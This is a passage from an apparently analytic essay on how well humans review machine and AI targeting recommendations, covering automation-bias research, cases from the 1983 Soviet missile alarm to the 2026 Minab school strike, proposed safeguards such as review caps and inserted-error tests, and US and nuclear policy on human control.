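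A short experiment also can't reproduce the trust that builds up with a system that is nearly always right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiments, about half the advice was wrong, so a participant who could check the pictures was often reminded to be careful. An officer whose system errs once in 50 recommendations may go a week without seeing a mistake.

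Asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's may reduce deference too, as it did in the logic-puzzle experiment, but analysts who use Maven see the software's label first. The aircraft experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the software flags nothing. Kahn and colleagues say their design couldn't measure these errors.

Participants may behave better because they know researchers are watching, as one reader of Schneier's post suggested about the Israeli study. Soldiers who have followed a public controversy about AI and civilian deaths know which answer looks responsible. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, makes the related point that in armed forces generally, leaders set the norms and subordinates may adopt or distrust a tool because others expect them to.

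Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers trusted a system more if it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left some control to humans and came under international oversight. Lushenko takes these preferences as evidence against the view that soldiers defer uncritically. But the survey measured what officers said they would trust and did not test whether they would catch a wrong recommendation.

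Some of the missing conditions could also make people more sceptical, since daily use exposes a system's faults and a tired commander may ignore a tool that takes effort to read. The experiments therefore show only that deference could be worse in the field than in the laboratory.

Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their test with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and other branches, who may rely on machines differently from 22-year-olds. They also note that an army's standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A survey of personal bias would miss this problem because the operators would be following procedure, so the researchers suggest studying whole teams in a laboratory.

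## Four military cases in which people reviewed a machine's output

Reviewers in real operations have faced the fatigue, danger and impatient superiors that short experiments leave out. The four cases here are a Soviet missile alarm in 1983, Patriot air-defence crews in the 2003 Iraq war, Israeli targeting in Gaza after October 2023 and the American war against Iran in 2026. Only the last two involve AI in the modern sense. All four became famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so we can't use them to estimate how often review fails.

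### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker south of Moscow, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The data came from satellites that monitored American missile fields for the glow of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

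Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and the country's leaders would decide how to respond. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, so every minute he spent checking left them one minute less to decide. He told the BBC in 2013 that no rule limited how long he could think, but that everyone knew delay took time from the leaders. After about five minutes he reported that the warning was a false alarm.

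He explained his reasons to David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. He knew the satellite system was new and had been rushed into service. Ground radar showed nothing. He also told the BBC that the operators watching the satellite's pictures had seen no missiles.

Some of these grounds were more independent of the warning than others. The pictures came from the same satellites, although people rather than a computer interpreted them. The radar was separate equipment under a different command centre. But it couldn't see beyond the horizon and would have taken some minutes longer to detect a real attack, so the lack of a radar detection proved little at first. Petrov's belief about the size of an attack didn't depend on any of the equipment.

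A calculation with invented numbers shows why that belief mattered. Suppose an attack comes on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights there is one real attack and about 100 false alarms, so even if the system never misses an attack, only about one alarm in 101 is real. Now suppose half of all false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in 20 would start that way. The chance that an alarm showing five missiles is real is then about one in 1,000.

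Petrov's reasoning was sensible but could have been wrong. An American planner who knew about it could have begun an attack with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts. Petrov said he was never sure, and he knew he had been right only after more than 20 minutes had passed without a strike. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

By Petrov's account, Soviet protocol required him to rely on the computer's readouts and treated the visual operators as a support service. He thought his civilian education had helped him, because his colleagues were career soldiers used to obeying orders. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. He suspected that a reward would have embarrassed the people responsible for the system.

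Most of this account comes from named witnesses, and much of it from Petrov himself years later. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed the popular version, saying that no one could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. That is a fair reply to the claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. But if he had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had perhaps 25 minutes to discover the mistake.

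### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that detects, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its crew must approve each launch ("in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system launches on its own unless the crew intervenes ("on the loop"). During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's crew approved this launch. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at the crew, who had about a minute to decide.

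The crew had little to check the machine's output against. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because of a power failure. An enemy missile wouldn't have answered either, so the crew couldn't tell from the silence which it was. They also lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

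The board also criticised the training and the classification criteria, which it found too broad. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little practice in recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt nobody. The Patriot didn't fire, so there was no launch to approve.

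On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that Patriot operators had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, reports in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to be ready in case the crew had to fire. He writes that the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone approving the engagement.

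The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The report said the system operated largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. Many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot battery, but the calculation shows how a small error rate can make most alarms false.

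John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades and studied the incidents at the Army's request. He recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a general had asked about operators' lack of vigilance and uncritical trust in automation. Hawley attributed these problems to how the Army had designed the crew's work and training, rather than to careless individuals. The Army had automated the crew's main tasks, left them with long periods of monitoring, which people do badly, and trained them through routine drills that gave little practice in questioning the machine. Tests years before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but this had little effect on training.

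A crew that trusts the system after such training is following its instructions. The Tornado case is therefore good evidence of institutional deference, even though no superior was pressing the crew to fire, and weaker evidence of a personal inclination to believe machines. The crew also had reason to fear that hesitating would get them killed, because the symbol on the screen indicated a missile aimed at their own radar.

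### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in +972 Magazine and Local Call with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described Lavender, a system that analysed surveillance data and marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Gospel, a separate system, recommended buildings and other structures to attack.

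According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's results by hand about two weeks into the war. It found that the system identified a person's affiliation correctly 90% of the time, and then approved general use of its lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had a loose link to a militant group or none at all. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this isn't a count of wrongful deaths. The 90% figure also depends on the intelligence used in the manual check, which may have been wrong.

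One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a policeman, a fighter's relative or a man who had been given a fighter's old phone. If the testimony is accurate, the review was nominal for most of the errors that mattered.

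The testimony doesn't show that the officers lacked time, however. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes. The officers had other work, and some described superiors shouting for more targets, but an officer who handles dozens of names a day could spend several minutes on each. The organisation's requirements therefore seem to explain the short checks better than a lack of time does. The officers said they were not required to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen a person.

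In an earlier investigation by Abraham, from November 2023, a source gave a similar account of the unit that worked with Gospel, saying that staff had no time to look deeply into a target and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Some evidence about Gospel is on the record. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military's target-generation system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously. The military has also publicly described using Gospel to produce targets quickly.

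The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which contradicts the officers' account of the software. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal and military criteria. Both accounts of the checks could be true, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did.

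Later reporting supports the officers' account of looser limits on civilian deaths, but doesn't confirm the 20 seconds or the 90%. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement and said it had followed the law.

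Those two numbers depend on anonymous testimony, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt the early reports of reviews lasting seconds. But the Brennan Center says media investigations found that the Israeli military didn't sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets. Israeli personnel were wary of software in an experiment, but that doesn't settle the question, because they had no superior demanding more targets.

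### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the first day's strikes hit more than 1,000 targets. The American total reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After three weeks, the American pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures relayed by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

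Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compared the first days of the Iran campaign with earlier campaigns. Even at the start of the war in Gaza, Israel appears to have hit about half as many targets as the two countries did in those first days in Iran. None of these figures measures how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

Accounts differ on what AI contributed. The Maven Smart System included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites sources quoted by the Washington Post, who said that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The accounts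 may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it.

Officials and contractors have said little that would settle this. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, predicted that people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. His remarks also advertise his company's product. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. Pentagon officials insist that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

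#### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives an independent count of 157 dead, including 123 children.

The school building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and the school gained three public entrances. The school also had a sports field painted on its asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, gave Central Command a record that still labelled the building as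 part of the base. Central Command officers used that record to create the strike coordinates, according to the preliminary findings summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026).

An analyst had raised concerns about the building in 2019, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), but The Decoder reports that the analyst's note sat in a tool with no link to the target database. The letter also says the school was on preselected "lists of verified targets". An officer who received such a list had some reason to think the targets had already been checked.

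The public evidence doesn't show that AI chose the school or misidentified it. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agree. These sources are anonymous, and officials may want to protect a system they depend on. But an old record, copied into a target list without anyone checking the building again, is enough to explain the mistake. Lawfare also blames the Pentagon, which had hired about 166 people for an earlier programme to reduce civilian harm. Lawfare argues that the programme was meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

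Maven could still have affected the strike indirectly, by letting planners use the old records faster than analysts could update them. This is plausible, but inferred from the pace of the campaign.

#### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

In July, anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders had approved the strikes despite receiving warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Common Dreams reports that the commanders had learned the intelligence needed fresh vetting. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources said the commanders ignored them for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review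 of intelligence tied to strike*.

If this is right, the failure was nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the software flagged a problem and people overrode the alert. But they did so to save time, and the sources don't suggest that they distrusted it.

Semafor is more sympathetic to the reviewers, who would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. The two accounts are compatible, because commanders may have known that many records were old without knowing which were wrong, and the reviewers below them may never have seen the warnings. A warning that covers much of a target list doesn't identify which entry is a school. The commanders would have had to delay many strikes or find analysts to check them all, and the reports don't establish whether they had enough analysts to do that before the war began.

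The military also had time to correct the record before the war. The United States chose when to start the war, and the building had looked like a school for about ten years. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The pressure of the first days may explain why commanders didn't stop to check, but it doesn't explain why the record was still wrong in February 2026.

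#### What officials and investigators have said

President Trump said on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike, ProPublica reports. By 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times. On 19 May Admiral Cooper of Central Command acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. In July Trump conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

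An officer from outside Central Command led the full investigation and submitted findings in April, and Central Command then kept them. Anonymous sources told Cohen that the military had also failed to order the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official disputed the implied criticism, saying that the independent investigation replaced that review and that the delay came from a need to examine the failures further. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

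In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike on the school and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The two strikes killed at least 178 civilians, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission found that the attacks were indiscriminate. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the finding doesn't depend on whether the attackers used AI.

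### Which pressures the evidence documents

| Case | Tempo | Opacity | Institutional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Documented by named testimony | Partly documented: Petrov saw a warning but not its cause | Documented by named testimony, but Petrov resisted it |
| Tornado, 2003 | Documented by an official inquiry | Partly documented: the crew saw a classification and lacked the wider air picture | Documented by an official inquiry, as training to trust the system |
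| F/A-18, 2003 | Inferred from the apparent missile attack | Inferred | Documented for Patriot crews in general |
| Lavender and Gospel | Claimed by anonymous officers | Inferred | Claimed by anonymous officers; the military says analysts verify each target independently |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Claimed by anonymous sources | Not shown | Inferred from the "verified" target lists |

The official evidence is strongest for Patriot, whose software predates modern AI. It is much weaker for the two recent cases, and the armed forces involved hold most of the records that could strengthen it.

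Of the three causes, opacity has the least support across the four cases. The officers who described Lavender said they weren't required to examine the data behind a name, which is different from being unable to. In Minab, a recent satellite image would have shown the painted playground. In both cases people failed to check evidence that existed, and a more explainable model wouldn't have made them check it.

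Only the Tornado inquiry directly answered whether a slower decision would have saved lives. It found that waiting probably would have, because the aircraft was about to change course and the machine would then have corrected itself.

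## Measures and rules meant to keep human review effective

A rule that target records expire unless somebody rechecks them might have saved the school in Minab. Each proposed remedy works against only some causes of failure. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and airports, because armed forces have published few trials.

### Slowing the flow of recommendations

The most direct way to limit time pressure is to cap the number of recommendations each reviewer may handle. In the hypothetical headquarters, each of the 10 reviewers has six hours a day for review, so a cap of 30 a day allows 12 minutes per recommendation. Together they can review 300 a day. If the software produces 3,000, the commander has to find more reviewers or leave 2,700 unused.

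Nobody seems to have tested such a cap on target review, but American law has long imposed one on a similar job, screening cervical smears. In the 1980s, journalists found laboratories that rushed through the smears and missed cancers, and Congress tightened the rules. A technician may now examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on them, an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technicians judged normal, which helps them check whether the extra time leads technicians to find more abnormalities.

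Software can also impose a minimum review time by delaying its advice or locking the "approve" button. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues studied 199 people who used AI advice to choose healthier meals. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to answer before seeing it, and some had to click to see it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

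Requiring a minimum review time does not ensure that reviewers examine the evidence, and officers who described Israel's Lavender targeting system said they were not required to examine it. In missile defence, a compulsory delay could also get the crew killed.

Of these measures, only checks made before the crisis help when the enemy sets the deadline. Staff can update lists of schools and hospitals, decide which strikes will need a full review, and practise recognising false alarms. The evidence for this is indirect. The Tornado inquiry blamed training and classification criteria that the US Army could have changed before the war. Such checks also go out of date. If 1% of the buildings on a list of 10,000 change use each year, about 100 entries will be wrong after a year.

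### Giving reviewers something to check

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points out that AI systems mostly lack signals that something has gone wrong, so users have to rely on general claims about accuracy. Radiologists, by contrast, learn to recognise a faulty MRI scan, for instance one where the patient breathed at the wrong moment, and pilots memorise what to do when a warning light comes on.

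A confidence score for each recommendation is meant to fill this gap. It helps if wrong answers tend to get lower scores, as they did in fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. But Buijsman and colleagues note that tiny changes to an image can make a system give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence. Reviewers can therefore use low scores to pick out targets that need a closer look, but a high score is a poor reason to skip the check, particularly if the enemy could have tampered with what the sensors pick up.

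Giving reviewers access to the underlying evidence has somewhat better support. In the same experiments, people who saw only the evidence avoided the harm that a wrong AI verdict did to other participants, although this benefit disappeared with practice. For a target, the evidence could be the original image, the source of an intercept and the date a person last checked the record. Displaying the date would take almost no effort. Explanations made Israeli personnel more willing to accept software's advice, but nobody has shown that the explanations prevented wrongful strikes.

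Karlan prefers interpretable models, other things being equal, but an experiment gives reason for caution. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its answers better. But they were no better at judging when to follow it, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

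Training people about a tool's known failures has also had mixed results. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Students who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked more of the data, but not all of it. In a 2000 flight-simulator experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the automation failed to report.

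A specific warning is probably more useful than a general one. An officer who knows that a classifier confuses tractors with missile launchers can check for farms nearby, whereas the Australian trainees, who were told only that labels could be wrong, may have ignored every label.

Reviewers also need to keep their own skills, or they will have little basis for questioning the machine's answer. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study of auditors with similar experience, in which those who had worked mainly with support software were worse at audit tasks. Regular practice without the system is the obvious remedy, though it reduces output somewhat.

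Senior officials may not know that AI helped to produce the advice they receive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once directed Project Maven, recommends that leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure lets an official ask an analyst for the original intelligence while there is still time, though it doesn't make the system less opaque.

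In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want suppliers to provide readable reasoning that faithfully reflects how the system reached its answer. Suppliers can already provide readable reasoning, but nobody can yet guarantee that it is faithful.

### Making refusal easier

An analyst who identifies an object before seeing the software's label forms an opinion that neither the software nor a superior has influenced. In the logic-puzzle experiment, time pressure had less effect on people who gave their own answer first. A headquarters with 3,000 recommendations a day can't do this for all of them, but it could do it for a random 5% (150 a day) and for every strike near a school or hospital.

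Protected refusal means that refusing a recommendation is no harder on the reviewer than approving it. For example, the software could require a written reason for either decision, and someone other than the colonel who wants the strike could write the reviewer's performance report. Even partial protection may help. In the earlier model, a wrong refusal was three times as bad for the reviewer as a wrong approval. She would start refusing doubtful recommendations once that ratio fell below about 2.7 (0.32 divided by 0.12).

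No published experiment seems to have tested protections for targeting staff who refuse to approve a strike. The nearest evidence comes from aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. The system gives American pilots some protection from penalties, and they use it heavily. But pilots file these reports after the flight, which is easier than stopping a strike while a superior officer is waiting.

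For decisions to go to war, Heng recommends better training, internal audit trails and challenge functions, which assign people to question assumptions. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people produced more original ideas when a group member sincerely disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. An official challenger is therefore useful, but a poor replacement for a lieutenant who believes the target is wrong.

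Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In Skitka's experiment from 2000, crews of two were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events the automation didn't report. A second reviewer won't add much unless they have a separate source of information and give their own answer before seeing the first reviewer's.

Audits after strikes can reveal mistakes that everyone missed, if investigators examine a random sample. If they examine only strikes reported in newspapers, they can't estimate how often review fails. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors, but there is no comparable evidence on strike audits. It is also difficult to make audits independent. Nguyen and Horowitz note that a June 2026 memorandum by President Trump places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.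 Central Command, which carried out the Minab strike, also held on to the investigation's findings.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose that a named person be accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets. If that person is a captain with 70 seconds per target, the rule determines who is blamed but changes little else. Making the officer who sets the pace of work accountable would do more good.

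### Testing reviewers with inserted errors

Airports already measure how well screeners notice rare threats. Software adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener notices it, and then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. A headquarters could test its reviewers in the same way by inserting false recommendations into their queue, such as a farm vehicle labelled as a launcher or a clinic recorded as a barracks. This is safest in exercises. In live operations, the software would have to remove every inserted target before an order could reach a weapon.

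Suppose reviewers face 50 inserted errors in a month and catch 15. Their catch rate is 15/50, or 30%. A rough 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.13

so the true rate is probably between 17% and 43%. The range should be wider if a few people reviewed most of the cases, because one careless reviewer could account for many of the misses.

The headquarters can then compare catch rates under different conditions. Suppose reviewers caught 10 of 25 inserted errors on quiet shifts and 5 of 25 on busy shifts. The rates are 40% and 20%, but the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points, so chance could explain it. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the headquarters would need about 80 inserted errors in each condition. It could test the effect of the time allowed per case in the same way. It should assign reviewers to conditions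 at random so that the best ones don't all end up on quiet shifts.

Testers who insert errors into AI recommendations also have to count how often reviewers refuse sound ones, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every error. If reviewers catch 30% of the inserted errors but also refuse 30% of sound recommendations, they are doing no better than chance. If they refuse only 3% of sound recommendations, they can distinguish faulty ones to some extent, though they still miss 70% of the errors.

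The share of recommendations that reviewers refuse can be calculated from any log, but it can't replace this test. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors and refuse 3% of sound recommendations will refuse about 3.5% of all recommendations if 2% are wrong, and 8.4% if 20% are wrong. Their refusal rate more than doubles even though they are no more careful. If a commander demands a higher rate, reviewers can meet the target by refusing recommendations in unimportant cases.

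Inserted errors can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors reviewers missed, a method software engineers have used since the 1970s. If reviewers catch 30% of the inserted errors and also find 12 real ones, there were probably about 40 real errors (12 / 0.3), and reviewers missed about 28 of them. If the catch rate could be from 17% to 43%, the number missed could be from about 59 down to 16. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as inserted ones, and it will be too low if the inserted errors are too obvious.

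Inserting errors to test reviewers may also make them more alert than usual, because errors become less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A short test may therefore overstate how well reviewers normally catch errors, but the added alertness is a good reason to keep inserting errors all year.

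### Whether control belongs in the design or at the last moment

If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, an army might do better to put its effort into the system before anyone uses it, as Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute. He thinks last-minute human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest, because people have little time, incomplete information and no second chance.

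Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked such a van to a threat. They look at its route, its timing and how the driver behaves. He argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle put them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect a tired soldier to do better. Any policy on firing at vans also has to balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing civilians, and he wants the armed force to set that balance in advance through doctrine and rules of engagement.

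People would still watch the system, but they would look for signs of general failure instead of reviewing individual strikes. This kind of monitoring detects problems slowly. If the share of wrongful strikes rises from 2% to 6%, a monitor can expect three mistakes in 50 strikes instead of one. Even at the 2% rate, three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and in war the monitor may not hear about any mistakes for weeks.

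Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that a human should decide whether to fire, using a case in which human judgement failed. In August 2009 Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped, but opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos doubts that software can judge which.

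The story supports Santoro at least as well as Ramos, since an experienced leader with several sources and full authority still got it wrong. A better reply to Santoro is that some errors arise only after planning is finished. A family can walk into a house at that point, and testing cannot reveal that. A drone pilot who sees children in the yard has information the system lacks, unlike the operator Santoro objects to relying on, who has "no more information than the system itself possesses".

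The value of a late check depends on whether the reviewer can see something the system can't and can still stop the strike. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to go on beyond a symbol on a screen, so better classification criteria would have helped more than another confirmation step. Planners can give the reviewer new information, for instance by requiring a fresh image of the target in the last ten minutes before a strike.

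Santoro is right that reviewing targets one at a time cannot reliably make up for a badly designed system. But controlling systems earlier requires testers who are well funded and independent. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

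### What American policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack, set a minimum review time, or protect an operator who refuses to attack a target chosen by a superior.

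The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover decision-support systems. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator. The policy can therefore cover a recommendation from a weapon's own software but not the same recommendation from a separate platform such as Maven.

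CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but the Pentagon would have to decide how much of an ordinary intelligence database counts as a weapon. Tan (2026) favours a more modest update of the existing categories in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

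On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, worried that a quick rewrite would weaken testing or limit operators' judgement. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused both by weapons and by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

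The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile put more detailed rules into its draft 2027 defence bill. As Liang describes them, systems would have to give controllers adequate monitoring data, let them intervene or shut the system down, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses, and assess how AI affects essential military skills. These provisions are more specific about information than the directive, and the log would help later reviewers learn how a system fails, but they set no minimum time for a decision. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon much more discretion, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

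### Nuclear weapons and the understandings with China

American nuclear policy goes further than the directive by covering decision support, at least in principle. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" as well as "executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. According to Shanahan, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would speed up decisions but remain subordinate to human authority. Under the defence act for 2025, AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

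In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these steps. It accompanied a memorandum that Trump's June 2026 order rescinded, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The draft Senate bill would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. None of these measures specifies how much time officials must have, what information they must see or what happens to an officer who doubts a warning.

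On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan calls the agreement nonbinding but encouraging. It covers the final decision, but he worries more about AI in ordinary intelligence systems, which could shape a leader's view of a crisis without the leader knowing. The statement does not define "control" or specify how much time or information the person deciding should have.

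Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises to keep a human in the loop create a false sense of security. They want states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and show that their systems meet it. To show this, analysts would draw an event tree that starts with a fault, then multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. American regulators set similar limits for accidents at nuclear power stations.

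Suppose AI falsely reports a missile threat once a year, backup systems miss 1 in 100 such errors, and human operators catch 30% of the rest. Then 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 false warnings a year would reach the country's leaders, or about one every 143 years. To keep the annual risk of a mistaken launch below 1 in 10 million, the leaders and the remaining safeguards would have to let fewer than one in 70,000 of those warnings end in a launch. Tests with inserted errors could measure the share that operators catch, but nobody could measure how often a warning that reached the leaders would end in a launch. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods have difficulty accounting for human and organisational factors, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify. They think the attempt would still be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

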